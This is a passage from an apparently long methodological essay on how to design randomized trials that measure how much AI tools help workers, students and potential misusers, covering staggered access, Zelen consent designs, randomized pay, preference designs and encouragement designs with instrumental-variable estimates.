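Another approach is to promise all participants AI access and randomize when they get it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes such a study in a course with 308 students. The researchers randomly gave participants access to an AI support system either soon after the first midterm exam or later, and everyone had access between the second and third midterms. Nobody withdrew, but only 155 students had agreed to join. The promise of later access may make waiting more acceptable, but about half the class still did not take part. This design also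 cannot measure long-term effects, because no control group remains once everyone has AI.

People who know they will get AI later may put off difficult work until then. People who have AI first may, by the time they lose it, have learned from it or fallen out of practice at working without it. Researchers can avoid these carryover effects by comparing only the first period, but then they can't compare each person's work with and without AI.

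### METR's list of options

After its second experiment, METR listed six ways to continue its research. For each one, the table shows the choice it removes or reduces and its main weakness.

| Option | Choice removed or reduced | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive sessions | Refusing to work without AI | Leaves out long projects |
| Fixed tasks | Withholding tasks | Tasks may be unlike people's own work |
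| AI or no AI for all of a developer's tasks | Withholding tasks | More refusals and less precision |
| Data on ordinary AI use | Joining an experiment | No random comparison |
| Questionnaires | Refusing to work without AI | People misjudge their own savings |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | All participants' choices | Does not measure what people gain |

METR has since tried several of these. It surveyed technical workers about change over time, which did not require taking AI away from anyone. According to METR, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. But they gave all three answers in 2026, so the apparent rise depends partly on how well they remembered the year before.

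Randomly assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none removes the main reason to withhold particular tasks, because submitting a task no longer risks losing AI for it. Developers without AI might still postpone some work until the study ends, so researchers would need a list of tasks or a measure of total output. However, someone who would accept losing AI on half their tasks may refuse to join a study with a 50% chance of losing it on all of them. METR therefore expects this design to make selection among developers worse.

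It also expects less statistical power, because differences between developers no longer cancel out. If AI has the same effect on everyone, the number of developers needed for the same precision grows by a factor of

1 + mρ / (1 − ρ)

where m is the number of tasks per developer and ρ is the share of the variation in task time that comes from differences between developers. METR's second experiment had about 14 tasks per developer. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 4.5, and METR would need about 257 developers instead of 57.

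### Opting in at all

When a company introduces an AI tool in stages, it can draw lots to decide who gets the tool first. The people still waiting then form a control group, and nobody has to volunteer. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that this opportunity is underused and fairly cheap, since many companies cannot give a new tool to everyone at once anyway.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 55 whole classes, with 7,200 students in total, either to introduce AI tools designed by their instructors or to wait one term. In an analysis of class averages, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51).

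Students did not choose whether their class got the tools, but they could choose whether to share their individual scores, and about 79% agreed to share them. In classes with AI, but not in the others, instructors removed the scores of students who refused. If weaker students refused more often, an analysis of individual scores would therefore overstate the benefit of AI. That analysis gave an effect of 0.32, while the class averages, which included everyone, gave 0.26. The difference is in the direction this bias would produce, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

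The instructors did volunteer. They had to propose an AI tool before the random assignment, and they could not already have built AI into the course systematically. The results may therefore not apply to instructors who dislike AI or adopted it early. Every control instructor introduced AI after the wait, which suggests that they were keen to use it.

Li and colleagues also excluded two AI classes from their main analysis because the instructors had not properly carried out their plans. One instructor did not have time to make the AI accurate enough. Excluding these classes brings back some selection, because an instructor who is short of time may also teach differently. Analyses that included both classes gave similar results.

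Assigning whole classes reduces precision, because students in the same class tend to have similar results. Li and colleagues had usable exam scores for 4,768 students, about 108 for each term of each class. If scores within a class had a correlation of 0.1, these students would provide about as much information as 400 students assigned individually. Comparing each class with its own results from earlier years recovers some of the lost precision.

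Businesses can similarly randomize across their workers or customers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer-service operations. On average, AI made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but service quality declined among the best performers. A trial of volunteers could miss such a decline if the best workers saw no need for AI and didn't sign up.

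*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments involving millions of users and products on an online retail platform. At that scale, self-selection by individual customers hardly matters. But a company can still choose to test the features it expects to do well, much as energy companies' choices distorted the early results in Allcott's study.

People randomly assigned access to a tool can still choose not to use it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly gave hospital patients free access to a chatbot before their appointments. Patients used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had access, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men, employed patients and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. An intention-to-treat estimate from this experiment therefore reflects a low rate of use.

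### AI in the control group

The longer a rollout takes, the more likely people in the control group are to find AI elsewhere or learn from colleagues who have it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested keeping the groups physically apart, lending participants restricted laptops or blocking AI websites on the network. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, when people could admit to using AI without penalty, though excluding those who did would reintroduce selection bias.

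Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by testing tools that control students could not easily get. Instructors had to design tools that went beyond students' ordinary use of AI, so allowing ChatGPT for homework did not qualify. The study therefore measures what custom tools add for students who may already use chatbots, rather than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

### Randomizing before asking for consent

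In 1979, the statistician Marvin Zelen proposed assigning patients to treatments at random before asking for their consent. *Zelen design clinical trials* (Simon, Shortreed and DeBar, 2021) describes two versions of this design. In the single-consent version, researchers offer the new treatment to one group and typically do not contact the other, which receives its usual care. In the double-consent version, they ask people in both groups to accept their assigned treatment. In both versions, researchers estimate the intention-to-treat effect.

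An employer could use the single-consent version by offering a new AI tool to a random half of its staff and comparing the two halves' ordinary performance records. Nobody would need to apply, and the control group would not be disappointed about missing out. But refusals would shrink the measured effect. If 40% accept the offer and the tool saves them 30 minutes a day, the average difference between the two halves is only 12 minutes. Detecting it would take more than six times as many people as a trial in which everyone accepted.

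The main ethical objection to Zelen's design is that it randomises people before they consent. Adamson, Cockayne and Puffer (2006) note in *Review of randomised trials using the post-randomised consent (Zelen's) design* that critics have also objected to the high rates at which patients switch treatments. According to Simon and colleagues, US rules for government-supported research allow random assignment without prior consent only if it adds no more than minimal risk, the study would otherwise be impracticable, and participants' rights and welfare do not suffer. Researchers must also give participants relevant information afterwards when appropriate.

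Simon and colleagues add that assignment to usual care must not restrict the services people can normally use. A Zelen trial therefore could not secretly assign developers to work without the AI they already have. This design would not have solved METR's problem, though it can measure what a new tool adds to existing ones.

### Randomizing the pay

Researchers can also learn about reluctant people by paying some of them more to join. The method has four steps:

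1. Draw a random sample from the target population and invite everyone in it.
2. Offer a randomly chosen part of the sample low pay and the rest high pay, and record how many join at each rate.
3. Within each pay group, randomly assign the people who join to work with or without AI.
4. Estimate the effect of AI separately for each pay group and compare the results.

Suppose a large company invites 2,000 of its programmers.

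| Pay per hour | Invited | Joined | Minutes AI saves per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 20 |
| $150 | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 32 |

Because the company set the pay at random, about 200 of the 500 programmers in the high-pay group would have joined for $50. The other 300 joined only because of the extra money. If p is the share who join and V is the average effect among them, with L for low pay and H for high pay, the effect for these reluctant programmers is

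(p_H V_H − p_L V_L) / (p_H − p_L) = (0.5 × 32 − 0.2 × 20) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 40 minutes

The reluctant programmers gain twice as much from AI as the willing ones, so a trial that paid only $50 would underestimate its benefit. The data still do not show how much AI would help the half who refused even $150.

This calculation assumes that everyone who would join for $50 would also join for $150, and that pay does not change how much AI helps. Hourly pay can violate the second assumption because it rewards people for working slowly. The company could recruit people at different rates and, once they have joined, tell everyone they will get the higher rate. Any remaining difference between the groups would reflect who joined.

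Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Selection in Surveys*, randomized the incentives for a Norwegian survey about the effects of the 2020 lockdown on work. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of 10,000 adults and invited most of them to answer online. It randomly varied their chance, from zero to 10%, of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Participation was 45.7% without an incentive and 51.6% with the two highest chances of winning.

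Official records showed the earnings of everyone in the sample, including people who did not respond. Before the lockdown, participants offered no incentive had earned 18% more than the overall population. Those offered the highest incentives had earned 30% more, so the bias grew even though more people took part. The higher pay METR suggests could similarly increase participation without reducing bias.

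An estimated 32% of the people who joined only because of a high incentive reported that they had been furloughed or become unemployed, compared with 3% of those who would have joined without payment. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, immigrant status or schooling, so weighting on those characteristics would not have removed the difference.

Dutz and colleagues distinguish people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it, and they found that incentives and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. An AI trial that used only reminders might mainly reach busy people who had missed the invitation and reveal little about those who refuse to work without AI.

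METR's pay cut between its two experiments cannot serve the same purpose, because METR did not randomly assign the lower rate. It also did not invite a random sample of developers, so nobody knows what share would have joined at either rate. METR could have learned more by randomly offering each new developer one rate or the other.

None of the uplift trials described above reports randomly varying participants' pay, and cost may be one reason. In the example, the company pays $10,000 for each hour worked by the low-pay group and $75,000 for each hour worked by the high-pay group. It would also need a larger sample. If the 32-minute estimate has a standard error of 6 minutes, the standard error is about 9.5 minutes for the smaller group's estimate and about 11 minutes for the 12-minute gap between the two estimates. The company would need roughly seven times as many participants to have an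 80% chance of detecting that gap.

### Recording what people would choose

Researchers can also ask participants which group they would prefer and then assign them at random. *Incorporating Participants' Welfare into Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2022) calls this a fully randomized preference design. The design shows whether a treatment works better for those who want it.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with this design. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The main analysis covered 944 people. Among those who had chosen AI, participants assigned to an AI rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than participants assigned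 to a human did. Among those who had chosen a human, the ratings did not differ significantly.

A study that recruited only people who wanted AI would therefore have overstated AI's advantage for everyone else. But these ratings did not measure performance. When Shi and colleagues had an AI model score the empathy in the AI's messages, they found no difference between messages to people who had wanted AI and messages to people who had not. Preference may change how people judge an AI tool without changing how much it helps them work.

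In a two-stage design, researchers randomly select some participants to choose whether to use AI, and randomly assign the rest to work with or without it. Suppose 60% of those given the choice pick AI, and everyone given the choice, including those who decline AI, completes an average of 9.8 tasks. Among the rest, those assigned to use AI average 10 tasks and those assigned to work without it average 8. The average effect of AI is then (9.8 − 8) / 0.6 = 3 tasks for people who prefer to use it and (10 − 9.8) / 0.4 = 0.5 tasks for people who prefer to work without it. This assumes that being allowed to choose does not itself affect performance.

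In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a study of programmers, the researchers put all 118 volunteers who preferred working with AI into the AI group for the first task and picked the no-AI group at random from the remaining volunteers. The first task therefore could not separate the effect of AI from differences between people who preferred AI and everyone else. The randomized trial in the second task used the 225 volunteers who were left, none of whom had expressed a preference for AI.

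Participants have little reason to state their preferences carefully if their answers don't affect their assignment. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) considers designs that reward truthful answers. For example, people who ask for AI could have a 70% chance of getting it, and everyone else a 30% chance. Researchers would then compare participants with and without AI within each preference group. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) examines how much researchers can learn about people's rankings of several options by varying the odds in this way.

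In *Selective trials*, Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg (2012) proposed trials in which participants can influence their chance of treatment, for instance through their willingness to pay. They were mainly concerned with effort that researchers cannot observe, since people who doubt a treatment may not try hard enough to benefit from it.

One way to run such a trial is to ask people for bids and then draw a price at random for each person. Those who bid at least that price pay it and get the treatment. People who bid more than the treatment is worth to them may overpay, and those who bid less may miss a price they would have accepted, so their best bid is what they think it is worth. If prices range evenly from $0 to $100, someone who bids $80 has an 80% chance of getting AI and someone who bids $20 has a 20% chance. Researchers can then compare people who made the same bid, some of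 whom got AI and some of whom didn't.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used random prices to measure how much people would pay to use an AI tool on a task with a $0.50 reward. The bids measured participants' confidence in the tool. They completed the task only if their bid was high enough, so those who bid too low could not serve as a control group that did the same task without AI.

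Researchers could reverse the auction for developers who already use AI, asking how much extra pay they would want to do a task without it. A developer who expects to lose 18 hours and values his time at $50 an hour would ask for about $900. He would do the task without AI only if a randomly drawn payment was at least that much. This could bring withheld tasks into a study, but it would be expensive and would produce the least data on work without AI for the tasks where developers most want to use it.

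### Why these designs do not reach attackers

Researchers running misuse trials can use fixed tasks, and they could vary pay at random to check whether reluctant novices gain more from AI than willing ones. But they have no list of attackers to sample from at random, and someone planning a crime has strong reasons to refuse to be watched, even for pay. Companies have real attackers among their customers, but randomly giving some customers weaker safeguards would endanger other people, and serious attacks are too rare for a useful comparison.

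## Encouragement designs

Some people refuse to give up AI for a study, and others will not use it even when it is free. In an encouragement design, researchers let people decide whether to use AI and randomize only a nudge towards using it, such as a reminder, a free licence or a training session. If enough people use AI because of the nudge, researchers can estimate how much AI helped them.

### Four responses to encouragement

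Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, developed the standard way to analyse encouragement designs. They sort people into four types by what each person would do with and without the encouragement.

| Type | Uses AI without encouragement | Uses AI with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes |
| Complier | No | Yes |
| Never-taker | No | No |
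| Defier | Yes | No |

A person's type depends on the encouragement, since someone who ignores an email may accept a free licence. Researchers see each person either with or without encouragement, so they often cannot tell which type someone is. For example, a person who uses AI after a reminder could be a complier or an always-taker. But if there are no defiers, researchers can still estimate how common each type is.

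### The effect among compliers

Suppose encouragement raises AI use from 40% to 60% and the average score by 2 points. The 40% who use AI without encouragement are always-takers. Another 40% are never-takers, who do not use it even with encouragement. The remaining 20% are compliers.

Always-takers and never-takers make the same choice either way. If encouragement affects scores only through AI use, their scores stay the same, and the whole 2-point rise comes from the compliers. Let Z be 1 for people who get the encouragement and 0 for everyone else, D be 1 for people who use AI, and Y be the score. If c is the share of compliers and L is the average effect of AI among them, then

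E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = cL

E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0] = c

Dividing the first line by the second gives

L = 2 / 0.20 = 10 points

The effect among compliers is therefore the effect of encouragement on the outcome (the intention-to-treat effect) divided by the effect of encouragement on use. Imbens and Angrist (1994) called this effect among compliers the local average treatment effect.

The scores below would produce these results, although researchers would see only the averages for whole groups of users and non-users.

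| Type | Share | Score without encouragement | Score with encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 40% | 70 | 70 |
| Compliers | 20% | 50 | 60 |
| Never-takers | 40% | 55 | 55 |
| Everyone | 100% | 60 | 62 |

If a researcher compared users with non-users among people who got no encouragement, the users would average 70 and the non-users about 53. Confounding would therefore make AI appear to add almost 17 points.

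The same division applies to Zelen's single-consent design. In the earlier example, 40% of staff accepted a new tool and the average saving across everyone offered it was 12 minutes, so the average among those who accepted was 12 / 0.4 = 30 minutes.

### What the estimate assumes

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

1. Researchers assign the encouragement at random.
2. The encouragement changes how many people use AI.
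3. The encouragement affects the outcome only by changing whether people use AI.
4. There are no defiers.

Researchers can make sure of random assignment, and they can measure the effect on use. They have to argue for the other two assumptions.

Defiers are probably rare, but they can exist. Morrison, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model*, give the example of someone who would have tried a new feature but refuses because a notification about it annoyed them. A training session that dwells on AI's mistakes could also put off people who would otherwise have used it. Suppose 25% of people are compliers who gain 10 points from AI, and 5% are defiers who would gain 30. Use still rises by 20 percentage points, but the estimate is

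(0.25 × 10 − 0.05 × 30) / 0.20 = 5 points

This estimate is half the true effect among compliers. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) points out that the error is usually small if defiers are much rarer than compliers.

The hardest assumption to defend is that encouragement affects the outcome only by changing who takes the treatment. *Instrumental Variables* discusses an experiment in which researchers sent letters to randomly chosen doctors, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients against flu. Vaccination rose from 18.9% to 30.8%, and flu-related hospital stays fell by 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the fall in hospital stays by the rise in vaccination gives a fall of about 12.5 points among compliers, with a standard error of 9 points. But the letter may also have led doctors to warn high-risk patients to avoid infection, including patients who would have had the vaccine anyway. The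 estimate would then wrongly include any benefit of that advice as an effect of the vaccine.

Encouragement to use AI can go wrong in similar ways:

- Training may teach people to plan their work better, which helps them even without AI. It may also make always-takers better at using AI. In a randomized experiment, Anand (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found that gains from AI depended on people's skill at getting, filtering and checking its answers, and not on their grades or prior knowledge.
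- A free licence may move always-takers from a free chatbot to a stronger model. They count as AI users either way, but their scores rise.
- The novelty of a new tool may make people work harder for a few weeks, whether or not they use it. If only its users work harder, the extra effort is part of the effect of use, but it may not last.
- A reminder from management may make people feel watched, so that even never-takers work harder.

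Dividing by the share of compliers magnifies small effects of this kind. If a training session raises everyone's score by 1 point for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate in the example rises by 1 / 0.20 = 5 points.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both groups similar attention, for example by sending the control group an equally enthusiastic email about something else. When the outcome is success or failure, they can also check whether encouragement raises the success rate by more percentage points than it raises AI use. If a reminder raises use by 5 points and success by 8, part of the increase in success must be due to chance or to the reminder helping people in some way other than by increasing AI use.

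### Alibaba's customer service agents

*Generative AI in Action* reports an experiment at Alibaba that used randomly assigned access as the encouragement. For four weeks in early 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 customer service agents who had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

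Agents with access used a suggestion in about 29% of their chats on an average day. About 18% of these agents never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. The control group could not use the assistant, so there were no always-takers or defiers.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use among compliers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
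| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 percentage points | −5.4 percentage points |

Neither access nor use had a significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days.

The effects of access are the changes that occurred when Alibaba provided the assistant and let agents decide whether to use it. The effects of use are the differences between using it in every chat and using it in none. Few agents used it in every chat, so these larger figures assume that the benefit grows in proportion to use.

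The study also defines "use" narrowly. An agent who read the AI's diagnosis and then replied in her own words counted as not using it. If reading helped her, the estimated effect of use is too large. The researchers checked for this among agents who had access but never used a suggestion, and found no significant effect on the main outcomes. That is reassuring, but with only about 520 such agents, the test could have missed a small effect.

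The compliers differed from agents as a whole. The fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings used suggestions in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the fifth with the highest. Access raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest. The estimated effects of using the suggestions were +2.14 points in the lowest group and −1.51 in the highest, which are very large on a five-point scale.

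The size of these differences is open to some doubt. The researchers grouped agents by their ratings over just four weeks, and people who have had an unusually bad month tend to improve afterwards even without help. In the lowest group, the average rating of agents with access rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect of access. The estimate therefore implies that there was almost no similar rebound in the control group.

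### Coding assistants at three companies

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments with GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies ran the experiments in 2022 and 2023 to help decide whether to adopt the tool. Copilot was then mainly an autocomplete for code, so the results are weak evidence about current coding agents, but the experiments illustrate the method well.

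Microsoft emailed a random half of 1,746 developers an invitation to sign up for Copilot. Only 8.5% did so in the first two weeks. Two reminders about five months later raised the figure to 42.5% within two weeks. Accenture gave access to 61% of 320 developers, offered them training and asked managers to encourage them, and over 60% adopted Copilot. The manufacturer invited all 3,054 of its developers but randomized the dates over about six weeks.

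The main outcome was the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that developers completed each week. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Company | Effect of access | Effect of adoption, same period | Effect of adoption, main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +3.9% (3.8) | +22.2% (22.0) | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | +9.4% (9.7) | +18.7% (19.0) | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Manufacturer | – | – | +54.0% (42.6) |
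| Combined | +4.7% (3.6) | +20.2% (14.4) | +26.1% (10.3) |

The first two columns of results cover only the period before the control groups got access. At Microsoft, the estimated effect of adoption is almost six times the effect of access, but its standard error is also almost six times as large. Dividing by a low adoption rate increases both, so the larger estimate is not stronger evidence. None of the estimates in these two columns is statistically significant.

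The main estimates are more precise because Cui and colleagues also used later data and gave more weight to periods when adoption differed most between the groups. If Copilot's effect changed over time, this weighting shifts the estimates toward its effect in those periods. The combined estimate is 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

Cui and colleagues left out an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. The experiment had incomplete data on who used Copilot, and its estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

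The encouragement may have affected output in ways other than through Copilot use. Microsoft's email described Copilot as a way to be more productive, while the control group received no message. Accenture's managers may have pushed their teams to produce more as well as to use the tool. These effects would have mattered little if the encouragement had raised adoption a lot, but during Microsoft's first 29 weeks the average difference in adoption was only about 18 percentage points. A direct effect of 1% on the output of everyone encouraged would have added more than 5 points to the estimate for that period.

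Different kinds of encouragement can also persuade different people. Cui and colleagues suggest that junior developers, who may gain most from Copilot, might be more likely to read every email. The people who respond may instead write little code and have less to gain. At Accenture, some developers may have adopted Copilot mainly to please their managers.

A non-randomized comparison of adopters and non-adopters over time gave an effect of 8% at Microsoft, well below the experimental estimate, and 53% at Accenture, well above it. The estimates are noisy, but they suggest that self-selection into using AI could bias results in opposite directions at different companies.

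### Choosing to use AI and choosing to join the study

An encouragement design addresses self-selection into using AI, because researchers compare everyone who got the encouragement, including people who ignored it, with everyone who did not. It does not address self-selection into the study. If researchers recruit volunteers and then send reminders to half of them, the result describes compliers among the volunteers.

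Suppose 30% of a company's staff volunteer for a study, and a fifth of both volunteers and non-volunteers are compliers. AI adds 10 points to the scores of compliers who volunteered and would add 4 points for compliers who did not. A study of volunteers finds an effect of 10 points, but the average among all the company's compliers is 5.8. To estimate that average correctly, researchers need to enrol the whole target population or a random sample of it. As with Zelen's single-consent design, an employer can often do this without asking anyone to volunteer.

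Even then, the estimate does not cover always-takers. Developers who refused to join METR's experiment could take part in an encouragement study, since nobody would ask them to give up AI. But they would use AI with or without a reminder, so their data would not show how much it helps them. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, researchers never see how always-takers would do without the treatment or how never-takers would do with it.

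In the example with 20% compliers, the effect among compliers is 10 points. If always-takers gain 25 points and never-takers gain nothing, the average effect across the population is 12 points. If both groups gain 2 points, the average is 3.6. The study would produce the same complier estimate in both cases. When the outcome is success or failure, the range of possible population averages is 1 − c wide, where c is the share of compliers, or 80 percentage points in this example. In the flu experiment, the range was from a 24-point fall in hospital stays to a 64-point rise.

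Some critics therefore question whether the complier effect is worth estimating. *Instrumental Variables* quotes the economist Angus Deaton as finding it "hard to make any sense of". Its reply is that researchers who ran a trial only on men should report the result for men and admit that it may not apply to women. That is a good reason to publish the estimate, but whether compliers are the right people to study depends on the question. They are if an employer is deciding whether to send the same reminder to more staff, but not if the aim is to measure how much AI helps its heaviest users.

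### When almost everyone already uses AI

As AI use spreads, there are fewer non-users to encourage. Yu and colleagues found that 95% of the penetration testers they surveyed had used AI for their testing. In a similar group, encouragement could raise that share by at most 5 percentage points.

The number of participants needed grows with 1 / c². Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and AI adds 10 points among compliers. The table shows roughly how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

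| Increase in AI use | People needed |
|---|---|
| 100 points (everyone complies) | 70 |
| 20 points | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 28,000 |

A weak encouragement also magnifies other errors. If the encouragement raises everyone's score by 1 point through something other than AI use, the estimate is 5 points too high when 20% of people are compliers and 20 points too high when 5% are. The few compliers may also be quite unlike other workers, because they had resisted using AI until the reminder.

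Adoption in the control group can also catch up during the study. Microsoft ended its experiment early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. By January 2024, 64% of the control group had adopted it, compared with 76% of the developers invited first.

Morrison and colleagues propose varying people's chance of encouragement according to their characteristics, which can make the estimated effect on compliers more precise. This helps only if there are enough compliers.

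Researchers can instead encourage the use of a less common tool, such as a new coding agent. The study then measures what the agent adds to the tools people already have. It also has to record which tools people use, because a reminder about one tool may lead them to use another. *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs* (Bai, Huang and Tabord-Meehan, 2024) describes how being offered a place in one preschool programme might make parents think better of preschool in general and choose a different programme.

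Suppose a reminder about a new agent leads 10% of staff to use it and another 10% to use a rival product, and each of them scores 10 points higher as a result. The average score across all staff rises by 2 points. If researchers record only use of the promoted agent, they will divide 2 by 0.10 and report an effect of 20 points, twice the true effect.

Researchers could also encourage people to use AI more often, which could work where most people have tried AI but use it irregularly. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of more than 7,000 knowledge workers with access to an AI assistant, who used it in 41% of weeks on average. However, a reminder may change people's AI use too little to allow a precise estimate. *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for treatments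 that vary by degree.

### Productivity and misuse

Encouragement designs suit questions about productivity because employers can contact their whole workforce, measure its output and encourage AI use without much risk. Employers rarely control exactly how staff work, so they often need to know the effect of offering a tool. The complier effect helps them predict what would happen if more people took up the offer.

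In misuse studies, researchers cannot encourage people to use AI for real attacks. A determined attacker would probably try AI without encouragement, which would make them an always-taker. Even if researchers could enrol such attackers, an encouragement design could not measure how much AI helps them.

Misuse trials also tend to have few successes, which makes the precision lost to weak encouragement an especially serious problem. If Active Site had only encouraged AI use and raised it by 20 percentage points, it would have needed 25 times as many participants (more than 3,800 instead of 153) to match the precision of a trial in which everyone complied.

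Paying novices to work with or without AI is more practical, because most of them will follow their assignment. The complier calculation can then correct for the few who do not. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 control participants reported using AI tools. If everyone in the AI group used AI, the correction would divide the measured effect by about 0.95, which would hardly change it.
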